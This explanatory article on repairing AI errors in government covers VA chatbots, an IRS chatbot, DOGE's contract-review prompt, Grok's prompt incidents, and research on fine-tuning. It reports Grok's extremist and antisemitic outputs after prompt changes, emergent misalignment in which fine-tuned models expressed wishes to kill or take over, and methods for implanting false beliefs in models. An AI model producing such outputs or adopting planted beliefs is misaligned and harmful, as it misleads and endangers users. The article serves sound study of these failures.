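VA's comparison has some merit. Doctors have long looked things up and taken responsibility for how they used what they found. A doctor who has just seen a patient can also check a draft against her own memory, unlike an asylum caseworker who never met the applicant. But she can't check a summary of ten years of other people's notes from memory, and unlike a list of search results, the summary doesn't direct her to the original notes. VA's own inventory also weakens the comparison. The department rates the public chatbot on VA.gov as high-impact, according to Military Times, although helping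 veterans find information is much closer to what a search engine does.

Relying on users also means that nobody is in a position to notice when several clinicians are correcting the same fault. The Inspector General, Cheryl Mason, said in WMAR's *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* that each professional was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a problem. VA told the station that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. VA did not answer when the station then asked whether clinicians had to verify AI-generated text before using it in a record.

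### What VA agreed to do

The OIG made three recommendations to John Bartrum, the under secretary for health, who heads VHA. It said VHA should define which clinical uses of the chatbots it permits and who oversees them, evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chatbots, and cover AI risks in its patient safety programmes. Bartrum accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two outright, with a target of April 2027 for all three. On the second, he went further than the OIG had asked, promising guidance to ensure that the chatbots undergo testing, impact assessment and monitoring when staff use them in clinical work.

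The January memorandum had already led VA to give the patient safety centre a place on a committee that assesses AI. In 2025 the centre had asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the reporting system's list of causes, but had received no formal decision. After the memorandum, the centre planned to work with the agency on adding an AI category in a forthcoming update, and to teach staff to recognise and report AI errors.

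A new category will help only if the person filing the report knows that AI was involved. A nurse who finds a mistake in a colleague's unlabelled note has no way of knowing whether AI was used. None of the three recommendations explicitly includes labelling notes. Bartrum's plan mentions "transparency mechanisms", which could include labels, but he didn't define the term.

In early July 2026, VA OIG's web page for *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* still listed all three recommendations as open. Bartrum's resignation took effect that month, and VA's chief AI officer had announced his departure in March, according to Bureaucracy Times. The work now falls largely to a group led jointly by the chief AI officer's team and VHA's National AI Institute, which had three staff when the inspectors asked.

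VA may also change its tools before the deadline. In September it asked companies for advice on supporting a new AI product for its whole workforce, according to ExecutiveGov's *VA Seeks Input on Enterprise AI Support Services*. The planned support includes collecting users' feedback to guide the product's development, but VA would still need a way to pass reports of clinical errors to the patient safety centre.

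### The tax survey that nobody read

Feedback is also useless if nobody reads it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a chatbot for people with unpaid taxes or overdue returns. When a session ends without a transfer to a human, the chatbot asks two questions about whether the information helped, then says that the IRS is collecting the answers to improve its service. IRS officials told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers, according to its report *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

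This chatbot gives preprogrammed responses on set topics, and officials said the technology includes no generative AI. Its errors are therefore much easier to find and fix than those of VA's chatbots. A broken link fails for every user who reaches it, so a single complaint can be enough to locate it, and a tester can confirm the repair with one click. When TIGTA's staff tested the chatbot in March 2025, they judged that 29 responses in 206 question paths needed improvement. Of 53 search terms, the chatbot failed to recognise 44 or answered them inadequately, in some cases by displaying computer code.

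The IRS gave a different account to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation within the agency, saying that it already collects survey data on its chatbots and voicebots. The two accounts may refer to different chatbots, since TIGTA examined only the one for tax collection.

After the audit, the IRS agreed to let users of that chatbot add written comments and asked its vendor to make the change. But TIGTA, which made nine recommendations, did not explicitly tell the IRS to start reading the answers to the two questions it already asks.

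## Changing the prompt in the VA contract review and in Grok

In March 2025, an engineer at VA used a language model to identify contracts the department might cancel. Outsiders can trace this system's errors more easily than those of most systems because the engineer published his code, and a source gave reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, a copy along with some of the results. The reporters then looked up the flagged contracts and checked which ones VA had cancelled, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025).

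### How the script judged a contract

The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. In February President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and VA had at least 76,000. Lavingia writes in *DOGE Days* that he arrived on 17 March. He had no experience of government or health care, and he told ProPublica that he finished the first version the next day, using AI to help write the code.

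Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the two requests that the script sent the model about each contract. The first asked for ten details, such as the vendor and the total value, and told the model to write "Not found" for anything missing. The second asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. Under its instructions, VA should keep direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and consultants whose work its own staff could not do. The model was to mark as munchable anything that was "multiple layers removed from veterans care" or that staff could easily take over. The prompt then listed 33 kinds of service to cancel and 25 to keep.

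Both requests included only the first 10,000 characters of the document. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English it is closer to 1,700. OpenAI's newer models could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that VA had already paid for.

The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable, including contracts for internet service for VA offices and for maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

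According to ProPublica, some wrong values came from outdated versions of contracts and others from irrelevant numbers on the page. One of those numbers may have been the small-business size standard, a revenue limit that appears on the first page of a common federal contract form and is $34 million in several industries. This is a guess, but it would explain why so many unrelated contracts got the same value. Anyone who sorted the results by value could have spotted the error.

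ProPublica didn't publish a graded random sample, so it is unclear from these examples what share of the 2,000 contracts the model flagged wrongly.

### Which faults a better prompt could fix

| Fault | Would a better prompt help? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contract marked munchable although the model found no information | Yes | Allow the answer "unclear" and send those contracts to a person |
| Overlapping lists of what to keep and what to cancel | Yes | Remove the overlaps and state which rule takes priority |
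| Undefined terms, such as "necessary consultants" | Partly | Add definitions and examples from VA's contracting staff |
| Wrong contract values | A little | Take the values from USASpending, a public database |
| Only the first pages included | No | Change the code or the model so that it covers the whole document |
| No information on VA's staffing or normal prices | No | Supply the data, or leave the judgement to people |

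The ceiling lift contract shows how several faults can combine. It described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients", but the model returned "Not found" for every detail. Perhaps the useful text came after the cut-off, or the software could not read the file. The model then labelled the contract munchable because it had no evidence of direct clinical support. The prompt included no option to report insufficient information. Adding one would not have supplied the missing information, but it would have sent the contract to somebody who could find it.

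The lists also conflicted. One listed "healthcare technology management", the usual hospital term for looking after medical equipment, as a service to cancel. Another listed "maintenance of critical medical equipment" as a service to keep. A contract for servicing lifts fits both. Similarly, the model flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services", although the prompt listed such work under important exceptions. The prompt contained the right rule in that case, so the fault lies partly in the conflict and partly in how the model handled it.

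Rewording the prompt could not have given the model the knowledge it lacked. The prompt asked it to consider whether maintenance prices were reasonable but gave it no prices for comparison. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica that this is hard even for a human. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar point about deciding which jobs VA could do in-house. That depends on the staff available, and VA had a hiring freeze at the time.

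Lavingia revised the prompt after finding errors. One passage of clarifications "based on past analysis errors" has three items, all instructing the model to cancel more. He thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only one kind of error can easily increase the other kind. Suppose VA could safely cancel 100 of 1,000 contracts, and the first prompt flags 60 of those and 45 that it should keep. A revised prompt flags 80 that it could cancel and 135 that it should keep. A team that looks only for missed savings would see its misses fall from 40 to 20, but would not see the share of correct flags fall from 57% to 37%. VA needed a test set of contracts graded by its own experts, including many that it had to keep.

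### What people did with the list

Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". VA told ProPublica that its staff reviewed each decision several times. By June 2025 ProPublica had found at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This does not prove that the script caused the cancellations, because VA could have chosen the same contracts for other reasons.

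Senators asked VA's inspector general to investigate, partly because of the use of algorithms. The resulting review covered 2,210 contract actions, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). VA had terminated 435 of them and reinstated another 100 after terminating them. The article includes no finding on the script.

The script also could not have caused some of the terminations, because they happened before Lavingia started work. On 21 February 2025, VA officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions. Four days later, DOGE representatives and VA advisers told them to go ahead with terminations although some reviews were unfinished. One of the contracts terminated that day paid for financial audits of invoices for disability examinations, and VA reinstated it about six months later. Third-party financial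 audits were the first exception in Lavingia's prompt, so if the model had followed that rule, it would have made a better decision on this contract than the people did.

VA also told Congress in May 2025 that it had cancelled contracts worth $120.9 billion. The inspectors put the value of the terminated contracts at about $1.1 billion. One contracting official blamed a dashboard for miscalculating values, and another official blamed staff who did not know the contracting terms. Military Times does not link the wrong totals to the inflated values from Lavingia's script, though he had suggested a dashboard for flagged contracts. One of the wrong entries was for $21 billion, far more than the $34 million that recurred among the script's values.

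### Grok's prompt changes in May and July 2025

Musk's AI company, xAI, develops Grok, a language model that replies to posts on his social network, X. US agencies also buy Grok. The Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and in September the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, agreed to a price of 42 cents per agency.

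On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

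An instruction about one topic in a system prompt can affect answers on any other topic. Lavingia's script had a milder form of this problem, because it put rules about cancelling contracts before a request for only names and figures.

The July incident was harder to explain. On 6 July xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the new line and stopped Grok from replying in text. On 12 July xAI said the cause was instead an update to other code late on 7 July, which had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These encouraged Grok to offend people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it answered. Some of those posts were extremist, so Grok's replies were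 too.

xAI said it had identified the harmful instructions by testing them separately, which is the right way to trace such a fault. It also said that the cause was independent of the underlying model. That is true in the sense that the weights had not changed. But the weights determine how a model responds to an instruction to be offensive, and a model with different training might have refused to praise Hitler under the same prompt. Outsiders could not test this, because they could not run the bot with the old instructions restored.

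Publishing the prompts helped journalists notice the line added on 6 July before the worst posts appeared. But a published file contains only what a company reports using, and the old instructions apparently reached the bot by another route. A reader who checked the file on the morning of 8 July would probably have missed them.

Agencies often use Grok through a different service from the bot on X, with different prompts, so these incidents don't establish that any agency received a faulty answer. They show how quickly a developer can change a system's behaviour without the customer knowing. An agency's contract determines whether it can demand to see the prompt or to be told when it changes.

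An agency can look for such changes by asking the model the same questions every day. If a prompt change makes 2% of answers wrong and the agency asks 50 varied questions, it has about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If the change lasts 16 hours, a test at a fixed time each day has a two-thirds chance of falling within that period. The overall chance of detecting the change is therefore only about 42%. Running the test every few hours would raise that chance.

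### Why a model can disregard its prompt

A model receives the system prompt as text, along with the user's message. The software marks the two apart, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. This priority is a tendency in the model's weights, not a rule that the software enforces, and the user's text also influences the answer.

Suppose that, without any instruction, a model is 50 times as likely to answer a legal question as to decline it. The agency adds an instruction to decline, which multiplies the odds of declining by 100. Those odds are now 2 to 1, so the model declines two times in three. If the model had started out only twice as likely to answer, the same instruction would make it decline about 98% of the time. Real models do not respond to instructions this uniformly, but the example shows why an instruction that works in a few tests can still fail on other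 questions.

*Control Illusion* (2025), by Yilin Geng and colleagues, tested how six models responded to conflicting instructions. Each test used a pair of simple instructions, such as to write in English and to write in French, with one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. A program could check which instruction the model had followed. On average, even the best model followed the system prompt less than half the time. Telling the models that an instruction came from someone with more authority or expertise influenced them more than putting it in the system prompt.

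These conflicts are artificial, and a model that answers a French speaker in French may be doing what most agencies want. Norman Mu and colleagues used more realistic material in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), including system prompts that people had written for public chatbots. They found that models often failed to apply relevant rules or to resolve conflicts between the rules and users' requests. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better, but not consistently. Further training on realistic examples also helped, but none of the methods made the models reliable.

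Models can miss instructions in a long prompt even when none of them conflict. For *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of required words, and varied the length of the list. Each word counted as one instruction. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%, leaving out about 160 words. The strongest models followed nearly all the instructions up to about 150, while others got worse much earlier. Models also tended to follow instructions near the start of the list more often.

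Including a word is much easier than deciding whether a contract supports patient care, so a prompt can become too complicated well before it has 150 rules. If a model follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all 20 in only about 67% of answers. These three studies cover models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. An agency should run similar tests on the model and prompt it uses.

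### Asking a model to check its own answer

One popular fix is to add an instruction such as "check your answer for mistakes". In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting an error in a model's own reasoning, for example that 5 × 16 is 96. They kept only tasks in which the model carried on without correcting the error, then asked it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong result. In another version, they also repeated the false claim as a message from the user.

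Each figure below comes from 30 arithmetic tasks.

| Model | Error flagged in its own reasoning | Error flagged when repeated as a user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77% | 93% |

The last two increases could be due to chance, but the other four are too large to explain that way. Repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning barely helped, so the improvement did not come just from drawing attention to the claim. Chen and colleagues think training has taught models to respond to statements from others, but not to pick out and reject one of their own.

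The test is harsher than ordinary use because it includes only errors that a model had already failed to correct. It also measures whether the model named the error, and models often reached the right final answer without mentioning it. Presenting the claim as someone else's changed the accuracy of final answers much less than it changed how often models named the error. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged every error in all versions of the test, though each version had only 10 to 13 trials. The study included no models released in 2026.

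Small changes in wording also mattered. Chen and colleagues wrote the audit instruction in five ways, and Qwen flagged between 10% and 33% of the planted errors. With a general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it flagged only 3%, or one task in 30. Chance could explain part of these differences, but they are large enough that an agency should test several wordings before choosing one. New York's auditors suspected that MyCity was similarly sensitive to users' wording.

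A self-check would not have fixed the contract script. Rereading the first pages of a contract still leaves out the rest, and if the model took $34 million from the wrong box, rereading would turn up the same number. Comparing the value with USASpending would catch that error because the comparison uses information from outside those pages.

When the evidence is in the text, a separate request may work better than asking the model to review its own reasoning. The agency could send a model the contract page and the statement "this contract is worth $34 million", and ask whether the page supports it. Such checks also produce false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 extracted values are wrong, and the check catches 90% of those but also rejects 5% of the correct ones, staff would have to look at 670 values to find 180 errors. An agency can't estimate the false alarms from Chen and colleagues' correction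 rates, because every task they scored for correction contained an error.

The surrounding instructions can also undo the benefit. When Chen and colleagues put a false claim in a block labelled as memory, Qwen adopted it in one of 30 tasks. After they added a sentence telling the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the model adopted the claim in 21. An agency that uses retrieval wants the model to rely on official pages, but an instruction to trust them completely could make it less likely to detect that two pages disagree.

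### What prompts do well

Prompts work well for setting the format of an answer. Lavingia's first request asked for ten numbered details and gave an example of a full description, which was sensible even though some of the values were wrong. Ordinary code can check for missing fields and send the request again if it finds any. Tone is also easy to adjust, and people can judge the result quickly. Prompts are usually less reliable for limiting scope. An instruction to refuse legal advice can still prevent many bad answers, but the agency also needs to count the legitimate questions it turns away.

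Developers can change a prompt quickly, which made the Grok incidents possible but also helps with repairs. Shortly after the July incident, xAI found that its newest model, Grok 4, sometimes answered "Hitler" when users asked for its surname, because it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier posts. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's. xAI changed the prompt and published the changes within days. Retraining the model would probably have taken much longer.

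An agency that discovers its chatbot is giving wrong advice about tips could tell it to refer those questions to a telephone line while staff correct the documents. If a rule must always hold, the agency should also enforce it in code. For example, Lavingia's script could have sent every contract with missing details to a person, whatever the model answered. Staff should save each version of the prompt with its test results so they can restore the old one if a change makes other answers worse.

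## Fine-tuning as a repair and what experiments show

A new prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model's old tendencies still compete with the instruction. Fine-tuning changes those tendencies by training the model further on selected examples. The instruction then doesn't have to be repeated in every request, but the training can also change other answers unintentionally.

### How fine-tuning works

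Suppose a benefits agency wants its assistant's answers to indicate when the guidance doesn't cover a question. Staff write pairs of examples, each with an input (a question and some retrieved passages) and the answer they want. The training software runs the model on the input and records the probability *p* the model gave to each word of the wanted answer. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over those words. The value of −ln *p* is 1.61 for a word with a probability of 0.2, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 0 for a probability of 1.

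The software then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This slope is the gradient, and each weight takes a small step against it:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient).

The learning rate sets the size of the step. The software repeats this for each batch of examples, and a full pass through all the examples is called an epoch. Each weight affects many answers, so a step that makes "the guidance doesn't say" more likely after one question also changes the probabilities after others. This is why the training can help with questions the staff never wrote down and why it has side effects.

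Updating every weight takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA might learn a matrix *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and a matrix *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*, so the software can use *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) puts the usual reduction at two to three orders of magnitude, with a small loss in quality. Removing the added matrices restores the old model exactly, which is useful if the repair goes wrong, but they can affect any answer while they are in place.

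### What an agency needs

Fine-tuning first requires examples. The experiments below used from a few thousand to more than 80,000, whereas New York's chatbot received about 2,200 questions in two months. Somebody would have had to write or check a correct answer to each. An agency could have another model write the examples, but reading them may not reveal everything a model would learn from them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studies one such case, in which a model prompted to love cats continues sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers can acquire the preference for cats, although cats never appear in the data.

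This effect does not occur in every model, and it is most consistent when both models derive from the same one. Hu and colleagues also developed a way to detect it by searching for the system prompt that best explains a set of training examples. In tests with four animals, their method found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. An agency could at least record which model wrote its examples and what prompt that model was given.

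The agency also needs access to either a model with published weights or a developer's fine-tuning service. A service may give less control, because the developer decides which settings customers can change. Finally, the agency needs a test set that covers the fault and, to detect regressions, a much wider range of questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. LoRA's matrices adjust one particular set of weights. They may not fit a different set, and if they did, adding them would produce nonsense. When a developer retires the model, the agency has to train and test again. It can reuse its examples but should check them first, because they may contain facts that the old model had learned and the new one hasn't.

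### New facts and lost answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that this difference between known and unknown facts matters. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, which the model had to answer from its weights alone, with no documents. Before training, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected many answers. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, and as highly known if its most likely answer was right with every set. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data while keeping the total number of training examples fixed.

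The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. The table compares models stopped early, after five to ten epochs, with models trained for 50 epochs, which had learned every training example.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy on all test questions | Accuracy on highly known questions |
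|---|---|---|
| Unknown only | 37.5%, then 25.8% | 95.6%, then 55.8% |
| Sometimes right before training | 43.6%, then 43.2% | 98.4%, then 97.5% |
| Natural mix | 43.5%, then 41.8% | 98.0%, then 95.5% |

In the first row, the model lost two fifths of its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before. Stopping training early avoided nearly all of that loss, mainly because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. Early stopping is therefore little help to an agency fine-tuning a model to teach it new facts.

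*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in small Qwen and Llama models. In the main experiment, accuracy on facts the model already knew, but that were not in the training data, peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Without the new facts, accuracy stayed stable. Gekhman worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also reproduces the effect, with more varied training data.

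Kaplan and colleagues found that the damage depended on how closely the new facts resembled old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Such resemblance could cause problems in government, where a new benefit often has nearly the same name as the one it replaces.

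Self-distillation penalises the model for moving its probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. In the experiments, it reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts to about two points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. LoRA and other limits on the weights helped much less, leaving accuracy on known facts at 78% to 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. An agency should therefore not assume that training only a small adapter will preserve what the model already knows.

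These experiments use large amounts of isolated facts, and ordinary fine-tuning seems to do less harm. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after different kinds of further training and mostly found low to moderate forgetting. Larger models generally forgot less. After instruction training, models lost the most on questions about culture and general knowledge but often improved at mathematics, so an average score could easily have hidden the losses.

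### When narrow training changes other behaviour

Side effects can also go beyond lost facts. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code. This behavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment, occurred in 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they gave interesting results, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

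Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences on subjects such as power, deception and violence. A separate model graded the completions. In one pair, the copy trained on secure code completed a sentence about being betrayed with ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code completed it with reaching for a gun. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, did so in both training runs. Three more did in one run.

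The models usually learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour changed. Schreiber and Goldstein kept an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task by stopping at the last version without significant misalignment. They had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the original instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. A customer of a fine-tuning service may likewise be able to lower the learning rate but not choose where training stops.

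Smaller models can't be assumed to be safe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even with the smallest LoRA adapters, whereas *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models that found rates well under 1%. The subject of the training data probably explains part of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite tests of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in which training on insecure code had no effect, but training on bad medical advice caused misalignment in about 42% of answers. The medical advice result is more relevant to government assistants, which give advice far more often than they write code.

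It is also hard to show that fine-tuning has repaired a model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct the misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of this rapid recovery disappeared. An agency could be misled in the same way if its staff wrote long, careful corrections to short, wrong answers, because the model might mostly learn to write longer answers.

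An agency might accidentally train a model on bad advice if it builds its examples from old chatbot answers, including some like New York's answer about taking workers' tips. A few such examples among thousands of good ones would probably do much less harm than the entirely bad datasets in these experiments. Still, the agency should test the retrained model on questions outside the subject being corrected.

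### Teaching a model one fact

Sometimes an agency wants to change a single fact in a model, such as the number of days for an appeal. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of doing this, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. It used 24 false facts, such as cakes baking at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F, so that the researchers could tell an implanted fact from the model's existing knowledge.

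For the first method, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the best. For the second, they directly edited the weights that store the fact, guided by the model's internals. For the third, they trained the model further on 40,000 documents that a model had written as if the fact were true, including news articles and textbook passages. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because otherwise the model tended to mention the new fact in unrelated answers, much as Grok did with South Africa.

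They then tested whether the model used the false fact in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the fact when challenged, in one test by a second model that generated arguments against it for four turns. The direct edits mostly failed to affect related tasks. The prompts did affect them, but the model often dropped the false fact when challenged. Only the training on documents usually passed both kinds of test, though it was weak for facts that contradicted basic science. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

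An agency would be implanting true and plausible facts, which should be easier than implanting false or implausible ones. But users don't normally try to argue a model out of an appeal deadline, so putting the fact in the prompt or a retrieved passage may be enough. Durability can even be a drawback, because if the deadline changes again, a model that has thoroughly learned the old one may be more likely to repeat it even when given the updated page.

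This kind of training also needs a new run for each set of facts, and Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found another drawback. They asked a small Qwen model whether various things were real or fictional and subtracted its average probability of "real" for the fictional ones from its average for the real ones. A large gap means the model can tell them apart. Training on documents about one false fact narrowed the gap but barely changed the scores on three standard ability tests, so an agency that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

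Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on thousands of facts, each stated in the prompt before a document about it, so that the model would learn to accept any fact given in the prompt. On simple questions about facts outside the training data, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. When challenged, the model still held to a fact less often than a model trained on that fact alone. The researchers also wanted the model not to mention where a fact came from, whereas an agency's benefits assistant should cite its source.

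Broader attitudes may be harder to implant than facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B was trained on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. This did not prevent the broad misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat during its training.

### The 60-question exam

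*Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, September 2026) describes a method meant to correct errors without such side effects. Kishore attached a small trained module to Google's Gemma 4 E2B and froze the model's own weights. Before each word, the module reads the model's last internal state and adjusts the scores used to calculate the next word's probabilities. He trained the module on 83,400 pairs of right and wrong answers, with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, much as in self-distillation. For comparison, he trained LoRA adapters on the same data.

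| Test | Original model | With the module | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, right answers out of 60 | 7 | 32 | 50 |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test, out of 200 | 125 | 125 | 64 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a text, out of 200 | 144 | 144 | 110 |
| Short reasoning test, out of 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Kishore writes that the module corrects 53.3% of the model's errors, but that figure is the module's exam score, 32 out of 60. The original model got 53 answers wrong, and the module reduced that number by 25, or 47%. It may have corrected more than 25 errors if it also made some of the original model's seven right answers wrong. If it did that to all seven, it could have corrected as many as 32 errors, or 60%.

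The exam is also a weak test of either rate. All 60 questions appear word for word in the training data, so a good score may mainly show that the module learned those answers. The module got 43% right on 120 reworded versions, but the rewording mostly added phrases such as "Can you answer:", and Kishore did not test the original model on these versions. The scoring program counted an answer as right if it contained the expected text, even if the rest of the answer contradicted that text. With only 60 questions, the 95% interval for the exam score is also wide, from 41% to 65%.

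LoRA reduced the model's MMLU score to 64 right answers, not far above the 50 that guessing would produce. Some of the drop may reflect the format of the answers. On a fourth benchmark, which Kishore excluded, the scoring program expected a single letter and gave the original model no marks because it wrote full sentences. If LoRA taught the model to write sentences on MMLU too, the model could have lost marks for right answers. Kishore also doesn't mention giving LoRA the penalty that protected the original model's behaviour. The comparison therefore doesn't show that LoRA has to damage a model this badly.

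The module needs white-box access, so an agency that rents a closed model could not use it. It was also slow on Kishore's computer, taking about 16 seconds to produce a 16-token answer (roughly a dozen words).

### When repairs outweigh new errors

Whether a repair like this is worthwhile depends heavily on how many answers were already right. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 400 of them wrong, and a fix corrects 53.3% of the wrong answers but breaks 1% of the 9,600 right ones. About 187 of the old errors remain and 96 new ones appear, so the total falls from 400 to about 283. If the fix instead corrected 47% of the wrong answers, the exam's net rate, and still broke 1% of the right ones, the total would fall to about 307.

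In general, if *W* answers are wrong and *R* are right, and the fix repairs a share *r* of the first and breaks a share *b* of the second, the number of errors afterwards is

*W*(1 − *r*) + *Rb*.

The fix reduces errors only if *b* is less than *rW*/*R*. In the example, it stops reducing errors if it breaks about 2.2% of right answers, or 2.0% at the lower repair rate. This limit becomes much lower as the assistant improves. The table uses the 47% repair rate.

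| Wrong answers out of 10,000 | Errors repaired | Share of right answers that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 943 | 11.8% |
| 400 | 189 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 47 | 0.5% |

The original model got only seven answers right on Kishore's exam, too few to measure the breakage rate *b*. The general tests are more useful for this because the original model got 269 answers right on MMLU and BoolQ together. The module's totals were identical. Even if none of those 269 answers broke, the 95% upper bound on *b* would be about 1.1%, so the module could have been breaking right answers as often as the fix in the example. Equal totals can also include new errors offset by repairs, which is why Harmon and colleagues count the two separately.

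LoRA reduced errors on the exam by 81%, but the model's BoolQ score fell from 144 to 110, a net loss of 24% of the right answers. At those rates, the 400 errors in the example would increase to about 2,340.

An agency can estimate *b* by retesting answers that were right before. If it retests 1,000 and ten are now wrong, the true rate plausibly lies between about 0.5% and 1.8%, and the upper end of that range is just under the 2.0% limit. Multiple-choice tests can mislead because a model that guesses right the first time and wrong the second appears to have forgotten the answer. Harmon and colleagues point out that two models guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would appear to forget 25% of the answers.

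The formula also weights all errors equally. If a new error did twice as much harm as an old one, perhaps because staff had already warned users about the known faults, the limit would halve to about 1.0% and the fix would bring no benefit. The new errors also usually affect different people, so a resident who now gets a wrong answer about her appeal doesn't benefit when someone else's question about parking is answered correctly.

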